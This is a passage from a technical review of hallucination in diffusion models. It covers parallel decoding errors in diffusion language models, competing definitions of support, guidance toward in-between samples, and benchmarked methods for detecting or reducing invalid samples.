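More training does not solve the problem. After fine-tuning on the queue tasks, LLaDA 1.5 scored close to 100% on all of them when it generated one token at a time. When it generated tokens in parallel, it could still accurately replace a customer at a given position, but it got worse at random replacement and shuffling. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first made the answer more predictable and reduced the errors, but it used eight times as many tokens. Two methods that let the sampler mask and redo earlier tokens without retraining the network did not help.

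### Remedies from 2026

Newer methods try to keep most of the speed by choosing more carefully which tokens to fill in together. In *PIG*, Fruytier, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained an extra network to estimate how filling in one token would change the uncertainty at other positions. The method uses these estimates to predict how many tokens would differ if the sampler filled them in one at a time. It adds tokens in order of confidence until the predicted number of differences reaches a limit. The extra network has about 2 million parameters and adds less than 0.1% to the computation. Another version stops adding tokens when it predicts that waiting would make the next ones much more reliable.

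They compared both versions with Fast-dLLM, which fills in every position where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. The figures below are for LLaDA with 8 billion parameters, at equal average speed. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems.

| Benchmark | Tokens per network run | Fast-dLLM | PIG | PIG with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10 | 51.4% | 70.5% | 56.0% |
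| GSM8K | 15 | 25.6% | 34.0% | 39.7% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 30.4% | 34.3% | 28.7% |
| HumanEval | 15 | 9.2% | 20.2% | 19.7% |

The gains are large at high speed, but accuracy still falls steeply as the sampler fills in more tokens at once. At roughly equal accuracy, the version without look-ahead filled in 1.13 to 1.66 times as many tokens per run as Fast-dLLM. On a smaller model, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-3B, both versions scored slightly lower than the model's own confidence rule on GSM8K at three tokens per run (83.7% versus 86.5%).

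In *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) changed the network's input instead. Normally, the network receives the same mask for an empty position in every step. They replaced that mask with a "soft token", a mixture of the mask's encoding and the encodings of the most likely candidates. The network can then adjust its prediction for each empty position to the candidates at the others before the sampler fills any of them.

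In one example, the answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", and choosing each word independently made "Harry Wars" the most likely result. With soft tokens, the most likely result was "Harry Potter". Here, blending tokens in the network's input helps prevent an invalid combination in its output.

The method needs no retraining, but its benefit varied widely. With four tokens per step, the model Dream solved 32.3% of HumanEval problems with soft tokens and 17.7% without them. With eight tokens per step on GSM8K, LLaDA-2.0 mini improved from 49.8% to 54.2%, while the original LLaDA stayed at 36.8%.

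Soft tokens do not remove the limit set by total correlation, because the sampler still chooses the tokens within each step independently. Kawamura and colleagues found evidence that the method works by moving probability towards one coherent answer. A model that always answered "New York" would never produce "New City", but its divergence from the data would be infinite because it would also never produce "Mexico City". Mathematics and programming benchmarks would not measure this loss of variety, because they accept any single correct answer.

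## Which support counts: training examples, classes or the true distribution

Blends and invalid recombinations are both errors because they fall outside the support. But papers on hallucination refer to different supports, and the same image can be outside one and inside another. Ashiq and colleagues define hallucinations by the constraints of the training distribution, yet they describe mode interpolation as producing samples between modes of the target distribution. Bhosale and colleagues use the true data distribution, which they say is unknown.

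### Four supports

*Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which each training picture was black with one small white circle. On a scale from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, the centre of every circle was either between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. We can treat these two groups as the classes "left" and "right", and suppose that in reality a circle can be anywhere.

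| Generated picture | Training set | Class "left" | Either class | All one-circle pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a training picture from "left" | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| New picture with a circle at 0.1 | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| New picture with a circle at 0.9 | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Circle at 0.5 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
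| Two circles | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

A generated picture isn't wrong just because it is outside the training set, since every new picture is outside it. The circle at 0.9 is wrong only if the user asked for "left". The picture with two circles is wrong under every definition.

The last two columns differ only because the training data leave out part of the true distribution. If the classes cover everything, the support of the true distribution is the union of the supports of its classes. Here the researchers removed the middle on purpose. If the true distribution had circles only at the sides, the circle at 0.5 would be a hallucination, even though the training pictures would be the same.

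### Four hard cases

A model trained only on young and old faces can generate a middle-aged face, which is outside the training set and both classes but inside the distribution of human faces. Deschenaux and colleagues made such a training set by filtering CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the faces they removed show that real faces exist between the two classes. The generated face is an error only if the aim was to reproduce the filtered collection.

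An image of a 4 superimposed on a 9 is outside any reasonable support. But people do write 4s with nearly closed tops, so the two classes may touch or overlap, and a digit halfway between them can be realistic handwriting even if nobody can tell which it is. Bhosale and colleagues count a generated digit as a hallucination if a classifier's confidence is below 98%, which would make the ambiguous digit an error. That criterion is sensible if the model should produce legible digits, but not if it should imitate handwriting.

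**A six-fingered hand** is outside the training set and every class if every hand in the dataset has five fingers. But some people have six fingers, so it is within the distribution of all human hands. If a model trained to represent human hands in general gave several percent of them six fingers, its main error would be generating them too often. A test of support alone would miss this error if ε were low enough to admit real six-fingered hands.

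**A sample requested as one class can land in another.** As with the dog generated from a prompt for a cat, the sample is outside the requested class but may be inside the true distribution. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, produced this error with two narrow clusters centred on −1 and +1, using a classifier to steer an unconditional diffusion model. When the classifier was linear, a noticeable share of the samples requested from one cluster ended in the other. Their runs with a better classifier used the same diffusion model and starting noise, so the weak linear classifier caused the error.

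### Why smoothing cannot tell the cases apart

Whether a sample between −1 and +1 is a correct generalization or a hallucination depends on what the training points represent. The points are the same in both cases, so the exact denoiser and the training loss are also the same, and training with the same random numbers produces the same network.

A larger dataset can provide stronger evidence that a gap is not due to chance. If circles were equally likely to appear at every position, the probability that 100 training pictures would all miss the middle 60% would be 0.4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁰. A statistician would conclude that something had kept circles out of the middle. But the pictures would not show whether the cause was a rule about valid pictures or a filter applied to the data, and denoising training does not involve deciding between the two.

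The spacing of the examples affects a smoothed denoiser, which blends close neighbours more readily than distant ones, as the Gaussian experiments showed. This blending works well if examples densely cover each surface and the classes are far apart.

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* points out that interpolating between skin tones gives valid hands, while interpolating between finger positions may give the wrong number of fingers. Changing skin tone alters nearly every pixel of the hand, whereas moving a finger alters relatively few. Two images that produce an invalid blend can therefore be closer in pixel distance than two that produce a valid one.

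The network's biases matter too. Deschenaux and colleagues found that their models struggled to fill in the range of rotations of three-dimensional objects, even though any angle between two valid ones is also valid.

### Training only on the extremes

Deschenaux and colleagues tested whether a diffusion model could generate images between two groups when its training data contained no such intermediates. For their main experiment, they selected 60,000 CelebA faces that were either clearly smiling or clearly not smiling. They trained a diffusion model on these faces without labels, and a separate classifier to distinguish the two groups in noisy images.

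Classifier guidance normally steers a sample towards one class by adding the gradient of that class's log probability to the score. Deschenaux and colleagues steered towards both classes at once, using

score(x, t) + λ∇log p(smile | x) + λ∇log p(no smile | x),

with a strength λ of 30. If the probability of a smile is p, the two added terms are the gradient of λ · log(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = ½. The guidance therefore pulls samples towards images that the classifier can't decide about.

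In the two-point example, this pull is enough to produce the midpoint even with the exact score. Guidance with an exact classifier changes the denoiser's output from tanh(x/t) to

(1 − 2λ) · tanh(x/t).

At λ = ½, the output is always 0, so every sample ends at the midpoint. A larger λ pulls samples there more strongly. Steering towards only one class has the opposite effect. *What does guidance do?* (2024) found that strong guidance drives samples to the extreme points of the requested class's support.

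The experiment therefore does not measure how often diffusion models blend without guidance. Unguided samples stayed at the extremes for smiles and age. For hair colour, where the training set contained only black and blond hair, 28 of 10,000 unguided samples fell in the middle range. Most of these showed brown hair, but some just showed blond hair in dim light or black hair in bright light.

With two training pictures, the exact calculation above would give one picture overlaid on the other. With guidance, the trained network instead generated coherent faces with slight smiles, so it had learned something about how faces vary that also applied between the two groups.

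To measure how well the samples covered the range, the researchers used another classifier to estimate the probability that each face was smiling. They calculated the KL divergence between the histogram of these probabilities and an even spread. A divergence of 0 means the histogram is perfectly even.

| Samples | KL divergence from an even spread |
|---|---|
| Smile, training faces | 3.17 |
| Smile, unguided | 3.5 |
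| Smile, guided towards both classes | 0.61 |
| Age, guided towards both classes | 0.66 |
| Hair colour, guided towards both classes | 0.46 |

These figures measure coverage rather than accuracy, because the true distribution of smiles is not even. Raising λ to 75 lowered the figure for smiles to 0.19 but caused more visible artifacts. With only 5,000 training faces, the guided samples still reached the middle, but the figure rose to 1.19 and the model began to copy training examples.

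The results would mean little if the filter had let through many slight smiles. Deschenaux and colleagues kept only faces on which five classifiers confidently agreed. They estimated that if each classifier wrongly accepted 15% of slight smiles, independently of the others, all five would accept about 0.008%, or about five faces in 60,000. The true number could be higher, because the classifiers are likely to make mistakes on the same faces.

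The circles provide a stronger test because the researchers controlled every position. With guidance towards both sides, an average of 78% of samples had a circle in the empty middle region, and another 4% had either no circle or two. The samples with a circle in the middle are useful new pictures if a circle may be anywhere, but those with no circle or two break the one-circle rule regardless of position.

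The data may not determine a single correct midpoint between two classes. Deschenaux and colleagues note that the midpoint between blond and black hair could be brown hair or hair that is half black and half blond. They also steered a model trained on ImageNet towards both "hen" and "jay", which produced blue chickens, but they caution that there may be no continuous range between the two birds.

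The later work on dynamic guidance, which shares a co-author with this study, uses guidance for the opposite purpose, to keep samples from falling between modes. A person still has to decide which blends are unwanted. To preserve useful blends, the researchers choose classes whose mixtures are invalid. In one example from their pictures with a single type of shape, guidance sharpened the score in the direction that changed a shape's type, but not in a direction that changed its position.

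### Does a class label prevent mixing?

A class-conditional model receives the requested label as an input, so in principle the other classes need not affect its samples. Samples can still fall in gaps within the requested class. Suppose one class consists of the points −3 and −1, and another of 1 and 3. With Chen's ramp and κ = 2, about 3.4% of samples from an unconditional model fall in the three gaps between neighbouring points, one of which is between the classes. A perfectly conditional model with the same κ avoids that gap, but 2.3% of its samples still fall between the two points of the requested class.

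Many theoretical models of guidance treat each class as a single Gaussian, which hides this problem. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) instead gives each class several modes.

Giving a diffusion model a class label does not keep all its samples on the data. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, trained a small conditional network on two tree-shaped classes in the plane, and many samples fell outside the main region of the requested class. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity and to a training objective that heavily penalizes missing any part of the data. Labels do improve overall quality. On 512-pixel ImageNet images, one of their models had an FID (lower is better) of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. But FID doesn't show whether the improvement came from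 less mixing between classes or fewer faults within them.

*MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for mixing between classes more directly by calculating the FID between pairs of ImageNet classes, such as lemons and park benches. A higher FID means that the classes are further apart. For all 28 pairs of eight classes, the FID was lower for a conditional model's samples than for real photographs, with averages of 249.8 and 298.1. Samples generated from the same noise with different labels also tended to share a layout.

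To explain the loss of separation, they propose a simple model of leakage. Write p(x|c) for the true distribution of class c and p(x) for that of all classes together. The model then generates from

(1 − η) · p(x|c) + η · p(x),

where η is the share of samples drawn from all classes regardless of the label. In this model every sample is valid, but some belong to the wrong class.

The FID results can't distinguish this from blending. One of the two terms in FID is the squared distance between the classes' average features. If that were the only term, an η of about 8.5% would explain the drop from 298.1 to 249.8. Moving every sample's features 8.5% of the way towards the overall average would reduce the distance by the same amount, but could put the samples between classes.

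Requesting a class can also fail because the starting noise favours another class. In the dynamic guidance experiments with one type of shape per picture, guidance towards a class chosen in advance removed only 11% of the invalid pictures. On the dataset from Aithal and colleagues, the same guidance increased the number of invalid pictures by 2%. The dynamic guidance researchers argue that a mismatch between the class and the noise forces the sampler to make large corrections, which can overshoot or fall short of the mode.

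Bhosale and colleagues found more errors with text prompts than without them. On handwritten digits, 1.8% of an unconditional latent model's samples failed the confidence test, compared with 23.0% for a text-conditioned model. The text-conditioned model also had a poor FID of 230, so poor overall image quality may explain its failures. But 19.8% of samples still failed in a version with tuned prompts, even though its FID was better than the unconditional model's (64 versus 77).

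Text prompts and other continuous conditions introduce another kind of smoothing. Suppose a model learns to return −1 for condition 0 and +1 for condition 1, and its output changes linearly between them. For condition ½, the denoiser returns 0 at every noise level, so every sample ends at 0, even though the denoiser is exact for both training conditions. This midpoint may be right if the conditions are ages, but not if they are "cat" and "dog".

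In *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) proved that smoothness across conditions can make a model combine scores from nearby conditions in this way. They trained models on handwritten digits, using each digit's position on a two-dimensional map as the condition. The models consistently departed from an ideal denoising process, even with more data or larger networks. The researchers measured this departure by comparing each model with the ideal process for that model's own outputs, so the results don't show how many generated digits were invalid.

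Together, these studies suggest that labels reduce mixing between classes but do not eliminate it. None of them separately counts samples between modes of the same class and samples between classes, so we don't know how much of the remaining error is within classes.

### Measuring support in real images

We can calculate whether a sample is in the effective support of a Gaussian mixture. Researchers working with photographs need a substitute for this calculation, and each substitute measures something slightly different.

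| Method | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed rules | Whether a picture satisfies written rules | Faults and rare combinations that the rules don't cover |
| Classifier confidence | Whether a picture clearly belongs to a known class | Invalid pictures that get a confident label |
| Precision | Whether a picture's features are close to those of real pictures | Small faults that barely change the features |
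| Human judgement | Whether a picture looks wrong to a person | Subtle faults, and differences between judges |

Checking samples against rules is fast and consistent. Bhosale and colleagues could check 100 chessboards in about 2.5 seconds, whereas human annotators needed about 12 minutes for 100 hands. The chess rules also let them divide valid positions into copies of training positions and new ones. But a legal position may never occur in a real game, so this test doesn't check samples against the full data distribution.

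A test based on classifier confidence can also reject valid pictures, such as the ambiguous 4. Bhosale and colleagues say they calibrated their detectors so that none flagged a real example. For the digits, this would require the classifier to be at least 98% confident on every real digit, including any it mislabels. A detector that accepts every available example may still reject valid pictures unlike any of them, which are the ones that matter for generalization.

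The dynamic guidance paper argues that hallucinations cannot be strictly defined for ImageNet and uses precision and Inception Score instead. Inception Score is high when a classifier confidently assigns each sample to one class and the samples together cover many classes. A mixture of two animals can therefore lower the score, but a dog with five legs may still score well because the classifier can confidently label it a dog.

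Precision estimates the support from real examples. The usual version draws a ball around each real image in a classifier's feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour. A sample counts as valid if it falls inside any ball. With only two real points, −1 and +1, and k = 1, each ball has a radius of 2, so the midpoint counts as valid. Large datasets have smaller balls in crowded regions, but an isolated image's ball can still extend across a gap.

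Deschenaux and colleagues found a related problem with recall when they compared samples with the 10,000 real faces whose smiles were most ambiguous. Guidance produced many more slight smiles, so recall should have risen, but it fell from 0.48 to 0.44. They suspect the features used for the comparison do not capture small differences in expression.

Human judgment is a more reliable way to detect missing fingers and similar faults than general-purpose features, but people disagree about borderline cases. In the text-to-image study of dynamic guidance, participants had different thresholds for calling an image a hallucination, even with strict guidelines.

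Withholding real images from training, as Deschenaux and colleagues did with slight smiles, partly solves this problem. If a sample closely resembles a withheld photograph, we know it is valid even though the model never saw that kind of image. A sample that resembles none of the withheld photographs could still be a hallucination or a valid image that nobody has photographed.

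## Detecting and reducing samples between modes

The simplest remedy for samples between modes is to find and discard them after generation. Other methods change the sampler or the training so that fewer appear, but sharpening the boundaries between modes can also make the samples less varied.

### Trajectory variance

At every sampling step, the denoiser estimates the finished sample. Aithal and colleagues measured how much this estimate varies between two steps, T₁ and T₂:

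Hal(x) = 1/|T₂ − T₁| · Σᵢ (x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − m)²,

where x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the estimate at step i and m is the average of the estimates over the interval. The filter discards samples whose variance exceeds a threshold.

On the Gaussian mixtures, the estimates for valid samples settled during the last 20 steps, while those for in-between samples kept changing. Chen's ramp may explain this difference, because the denoiser is flat close to a training point and slopes in the gap between training points. Where it is flat, a small change in the noisy point leaves the estimate unchanged. In the gap, with κ = 2 and t = 0.04, moving the noisy point by 0.1 changes the estimate by 0.17. A stochastic sampler moves the noisy point at random in every step, so the estimate keeps changing there.

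A deterministic sampler adds no such noise. In Chen's model, a sample that ends at 0.5 has an estimate of exactly 0.5 at every stage after smoothing begins, so the estimate's variance over those steps is zero. Aithal and colleagues describe another version that should avoid this problem by adding fresh noise to the finished sample at several levels and comparing the resulting estimates. At t = 0.01, the estimate for a sample at 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 0.125, compared with about 0.01 for a sample at +1.

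The interval was chosen separately for each dataset. It was the last 15 steps for the mixture on a line and the last 20 for the grid. For the shapes, where steps count down from 1,000, it ran from step 850 to step 700. The picture hardly changes after step 700.

| Data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
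| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands (about 130 labelled pictures) | 80% | 81% |

The filter's usefulness at these rates depends on how common invalid samples are. If 5% of 10,000 shape pictures are invalid, the filter removes 475 of the 500 invalid pictures along with 475 valid ones, which lowers the invalid share to 0.3%. For the hand pictures, the share would fall from 31% to about 10%. But if only 0.25% of samples are invalid, as in the one-dimensional experiment by Chandran and colleagues, the filter discards about eight valid samples for every invalid one.

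The number of shapes may also confound the result for shapes. More pixels change while a picture with an extra square forms, which alone could raise its variance. Comparing valid and invalid pictures with the same number of shapes would rule this out.

### Later tests of the filter

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* reports much weaker results. Discarding the 10% of pictures with the highest variance removed 11.6% of the invalid pictures in its own shapes dataset, 17.6% in the dataset from Aithal and colleagues, and 9.2% of the faulty hands. Discarding the same number of pictures at random would remove about 10%, so the filter did about as well as chance on two of the three datasets, even though the researchers had searched for good settings around the published ones.

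These tests used a deterministic sampler with 25 to 50 steps. The same researchers used a stochastic sampler on the grid of Gaussians, where discarding 5% of the samples removed 71% of the invalid ones for their longest-trained model. This fits the idea that the filter depends on noise in the sampler.

Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because trajectory variance separated faulty from correct hands well when Sobieski and colleagues used a deterministic sampler with 40 steps. They chose the best interval using the same 128 pictures on which they tested it, which inflates the result, but it shows that the choice of interval matters.

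They also tested a spatial measure, which is how far the finished pictures spread when the starting noise is changed slightly and the picture is generated again. It worked at least as well as trajectory variance, but making 32 such changes per sample requires 32 extra generation runs. Their estimate of local dimension, which separated the hands best, needs only 32 extra network evaluations on the finished picture.

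Similar measures work in world models, which predict how an environment will change after a chosen action. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports that errors were more likely when the estimate of the clean result moved a lot in the second half of sampling, and when runs from different starting noise disagreed. These errors were concentrated in situations that the training data covered poorly, so the measures may detect uncertainty in general rather than samples between modes.

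*When to Lock Attention* uses trajectory variance to adjust video editing. When the variance rises in the last 20 steps, the method copies more of the original background and follows the text prompt more strongly.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that several measures based on trajectory variance failed to detect "relational" hallucinations, in which the relationship between variables is wrong. A measure that combined different errors worked best.

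### Choosing a target during sampling

Dynamic guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy pictures. At each step within a chosen interval, the algorithm:

1. finds the class c* that the classifier considers most likely for the current noisy picture
2. adds λ∇log p(c*|x) to the score, where λ is the strength of the guidance
3. takes an ordinary sampling step with the new score.

The target can change from step to step. On ImageNet, it changed at least twice for most samples.

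In the two-point example, an exact classifier with λ = 1 changes the exact denoiser's output from tanh(x/t) to +1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x. If guidance acts from t = 1 to t = 0.04, every point ends up at least 0.8 from the midpoint. Chen's ramp with κ = 2 then covers only the region between −0.6 and 0.6, so no sample stays in the gap.

Starting the guidance at t = 0.04 would be too late. At x = 0.3, the exact classifier already gives +1 a probability close to 1, so the added term changes the denoiser's output by less than a millionth. Guidance must act before the classifier's probability for either class gets this close to 1, or the classifier must be smooth.

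On ImageNet, limiting guidance to steps 800 through 400 of a countdown from 1,000 raised precision from 0.73 to 0.77 and recall from 0.33 to 0.52, compared with guidance at every step.

Besides the reductions on shapes, dynamic guidance removed 45% of faulty hands, while guidance towards a fixed class removed 18%. The researchers labelled 3,000 hands for this test. On the grid of Gaussians, dynamic guidance removed 70% to 76% of the invalid samples.

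The method slows sampling only slightly, from 351 to 380 seconds for 160 ImageNet pictures. The classifier adds more work because it has to be trained, and it needs classes whose mixtures are invalid. For ImageNet, the researchers also grouped similar pictures automatically into 5,000 classes, which gave about the same precision as the real labels. Training that classifier took 50 hours on four graphics processors.

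### Sharpening the score without labels

Karras and colleagues had already proposed a way to correct a model without a classifier in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024). It compares the model with a smaller or less trained version and moves away from the weaker one's estimate:

D_guided = D_good + (w − 1) · (D_good − D_weak).

Guiding a model with a weaker one helps if both make the same kind of error and the weaker one makes it more strongly. Suppose the good model's ramp has κ = 2 and the weak model's has κ = 1, with smoothing from t = 0.04. At x = 0.3, their outputs are 0.5 and 0.375, so guidance with w = 2 returns 0.625. Following the guided outputs down to zero noise in the deterministic model reduces the share of in-between samples from 2.3% to 0.3%. Each step requires one evaluation of the weaker model.

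Chandran and colleagues correct the score using only the original network. For data on a line, their formula is

s_sharp(x) = s(x) − α · [s(x + h) + s(x − h) − 2s(x)] / h².

The fraction estimates the second derivative of the score from two nearby points, and α sets the strength of the correction. In two dimensions, the method needs four nearby points.

Checking every pixel separately would be too slow for images, so the method shifts all the pixels at once, each by +h or −h at random. It evaluates the network at that point and at the point with every shift reversed. The average of the same fraction over many random choices gives the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. Chandran and colleagues used three random choices, so each corrected step takes six extra evaluations. Correcting 200 of 1,000 steps makes sampling take about 2.2 times as much computation.

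The method worked well on the Gaussians, but on shapes, repeated shapes decreased and blank pictures increased by the same amount. Chandran and colleagues call the correction destructive and consider it less suitable for tasks such as designing new proteins, where an uncertain sample might develop into something useful.

The second derivative may also help locate errors. It peaked partway through sampling for most invalid pictures, often at the pixels of the extra shape. But it also peaked for some valid pictures in which an extra shape appeared and later vanished, so discarding every sample with a peak would remove some valid ones.

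### Penalizing smoothness during training

Bhosale and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, variance-guided score modulation, adds a penalty for a score that changes too gradually:

penalty = average of 1 / (‖J‖² + η),

where J is the matrix of the score's derivatives and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when J is small. Its weight grows as the noise falls, in proportion to one over the noise standard deviation.

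For the Gaussian mixtures, J was calculated directly from nearby values of the score. The share of invalid samples fell from 0.0052% to 0.0027% on the line, but only from 1.18% to 1.08% in the grid.

For images, J is too large to calculate, so the method uses a network that also predicts a variance σ² for each pixel's next step, and replaces J with −1/σ². This is a poor substitute between modes. At the midpoint of the two-point example, the slope of the exact score at t = 0.04 is +600, but −1/σ² is always negative. The penalty therefore rewards confidence about the next step rather than a sharp boundary between modes.

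The results on pictures were nevertheless larger. The following figures are shares of invalid pictures.

| Dataset | Pixel model | With penalty | Latent model | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Chessboards | 71.0% | 56.0% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

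Bhosale and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of up to about 25%, which must mean percentage points, because the largest drop, on shapes, is 26.5 points, or 90% of the invalid pictures. Each result comes from 600 pictures. In another comparison in the same paper, the pixel model's starting rate on hands is 11.0% instead of 23.3%, so the size of the improvement on hands is uncertain.

The penalty doesn't slow sampling, but it requires retraining or fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning an existing latent model with the penalty gave 19.7% faulty hands, compared with 25.7% without it. If the penalty is too strong, it outweighs the denoising objective and the number of invalid samples rises again.

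### Changing attention or the local dimension

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Adaptive Attention Modulation* (Oorloff, Yacoob and Shrivastava, 2025) changes how the network combines information from different parts of a picture. Attention gives each part a weight proportional to exp(similarity/T), where T is a temperature. Raising T spreads the weight more evenly instead of concentrating it on the most similar parts.

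Changing the temperature repaired some faulty hands, but no single temperature repaired them all. The method therefore adjusts the temperature during denoising, using a separate detector that compares the partly denoised image with real ones. The method requires the training data and a network with attention. Bhosale and colleagues quote its published error rates as 9.2% on hands and 5.7% on digits.

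Sobieski and colleagues' method, intrinsic quenching, is meant to lower a sample's local dimension. Late in sampling, it applies their noise-prediction test to the current estimate of the clean picture and moves the sample in the direction that reduces the error. It does not change samples whose error is already below a threshold, and it needs no labels, training data or second model.

They compared it with dynamic guidance, attention modulation and *RODS* (2025), a method that corrects a sample when the sampler's direction becomes unstable. The table gives the percentage of invalid samples. For *RODS*, it shows the better of two versions on each dataset.

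| Dataset | No correction | Dynamic guidance | Attention modulation | *RODS* | Intrinsic quenching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 25.8 | 9.0 |
| Human faces | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Animal faces | 6.9 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 37.3 | 23.6 | 34.8 | 41.8 | 10.2 |
| Shapes | 25.8 | 27.3 | 55.5 | 28.9 | 9.4 |
| Grid of Gaussians | 20.2 | 11.1 | – | 10.4 | 8.9 |

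Sobieski and colleagues found that dynamic guidance helped on the grid and the digits, but they did not reproduce its earlier gains on hands and shapes. They trained their own classifiers and used different samplers, so the method may be sensitive to these choices. They also had an interest in the outcome. Two machine learning researchers judged the pictures without being told which method had produced each one, but each method's pictures always appeared in the same position on the screen, so the judges could have learned to recognize the best method by its position.

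Intrinsic quenching is harder to use on large models. On Stable Diffusion XL, it lowered the share of faulty hands from 77.1% to 53.1%. No single setting worked for every type of fault, although Sobieski and colleagues could easily find a suitable setting for each picture. A complicated background also raises the local dimension, so valid and faulty pictures can have the same value.

Adding a few stochastic steps at the end of deterministic sampling is the change that requires the least computation, but it does not correct the score. Ashiq and colleagues tested it on Gaussian mixtures.

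### The cost in variety and copying

A boundary between modes can look like a gap between two training examples of the same mode, which is a problem for all the sharpening methods. If a method sharpens the score across a gap that holds valid samples, the model generates copies of training examples instead of new samples.

Dynamic guidance uses its classes to identify which gaps are real, but the smoothness penalty and the second-derivative correction have no information about this. Zhou and colleagues reduced copying by making the score smoother, so a sharper score should increase copying, at least when the training set is small.

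Bhosale and colleagues used chessboards to test whether their model copied its training data. Of 190,000 generated boards, 60,842 were legal and absent from the training set without their method, and 77,421 were with it. Learning the variances without the penalty raised the number to 69,950, more than half of the gain. The result is evidence against copying in this case, but chess has so many legal positions that a model is unlikely to repeat a training board by accident. A small dataset of hands or faces would be a harder test.

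The same researchers say that dynamic guidance causes mode collapse, citing its results on ImageNet. Its recall there was only 0.23, compared with 0.51 for their own latent model, though its precision was higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.68. Both measures use features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions.

The results in the dynamic guidance paper weaken this charge, although the paper does not respond to it. Its model already had a recall of 0.26 without guidance. The figure of 0.23 comes from λ = 20, the strongest guidance tested. At λ = 10, recall was still 0.26 and precision was higher, at 0.77. Most of the difference in recall therefore comes from comparing two different base models.

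Other evidence shows that dynamic guidance distorts how often modes appear, but not that it loses most of them. With features from the Inception classifier, recall fell from 0.61 to 0.52 at λ = 10. Some ImageNet classes appeared too often, and rebalancing them improved the FID from 25.6 to 15.5. The dynamic guidance researchers acknowledge that the classifier can favour classes that are easy to recognize. Sobieski and colleagues also found that the method sampled the grid of Gaussians unevenly.

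Intrinsic quenching carries a different risk, which is that the model may copy its training data. The method lowers the local dimension, and Sobieski and colleagues note that an unusually low local dimension is a sign of memorization. The generated hands became slightly less diverse, but they found that this was because the method removed faulty hands, which had inflated the diversity measure. Diversity among correct hands was unchanged. Their main comparison does not measure copying, so we do not know whether the method increases it.

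### Which methods could prevent recombination

The cube example showed that sharpening each part cannot prevent an invalid combination of parts that are already sharp. Trajectory variance would not detect such a combination either, because each coordinate settles as firmly at a forbidden corner as at a valid one. This may be why such measures failed to detect relational errors in time series.

A method can only help if it uses information about the whole sample. Dynamic guidance can do this if its classifier distinguishes the valid combinations of parts. In the earlier example, the noisy point is at (0.8, 0.9, −0.1) and most likely came from the valid corner (1, 1, 1). At t = 1, the separate denoiser estimates the third coordinate as −0.10, and an exact classifier with λ = 1 raises this to 0.51, which pulls the point towards the valid corner. At t = 0.25, the classifier is almost certain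 and changes the estimate only from −0.38 to −0.37. Guidance can therefore prevent a recombination early in sampling, but it may be unable to do so later.

The cube has four valid corners and the shapes dataset has eight valid combinations, so a classifier can learn them all. It cannot learn all 10⁴⁴ chess positions. Grouping similar pictures into classes would not help, because a legal position and an illegal one with an extra king look almost the same.

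Attention modulation more than doubled the share of invalid shape pictures in the comparison by Sobieski and colleagues, although it could in principle reduce them, because attention carries information between distant parts of a picture.

Chess is the closest test of the smoothness penalty. Illegal boards can contain two white kings, each drawn perfectly. The penalty removed only about a fifth of the illegal boards for both the pixel and the latent model. Counting the errors by which rule they break would show whether the penalty mainly removed badly drawn pieces or also reduced impossible combinations of pieces.

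A program that checks generated pictures against written rules can reject recombinations, but it does not improve the model unless the accepted pictures are added to the training set.

### Training on generated pictures

Errors can accumulate if each new model trains on the previous model's output. Aithal and colleagues tested this with the grid of 25 Gaussians. They trained a model on real data, generated 100,000 samples, trained a new model on those samples alone, and repeated the process. Samples between modes became more common with each generation, and by generation 20 the modes had almost merged into one.

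If each model reproduced its training data and added 1.2% of new in-between samples, about 21% of the samples would be invalid after 20 generations. The observed decline was faster, which suggests feedback. Once samples fill part of a gap, the next model learns a smoother score there and puts more samples in it. The share of pictures with repeated shapes also started at about 5% and grew faster with each generation.

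Aithal and colleagues then generated more samples than they needed and used trajectory variance to discard those that seemed most likely to be invalid before training the next model. On the grid and the shapes, invalid samples increased more slowly than when samples were discarded at random. For handwritten digits, they generated 65,000 images per generation and kept 60,000. FID still worsened over the generations, but more slowly than with random selection.

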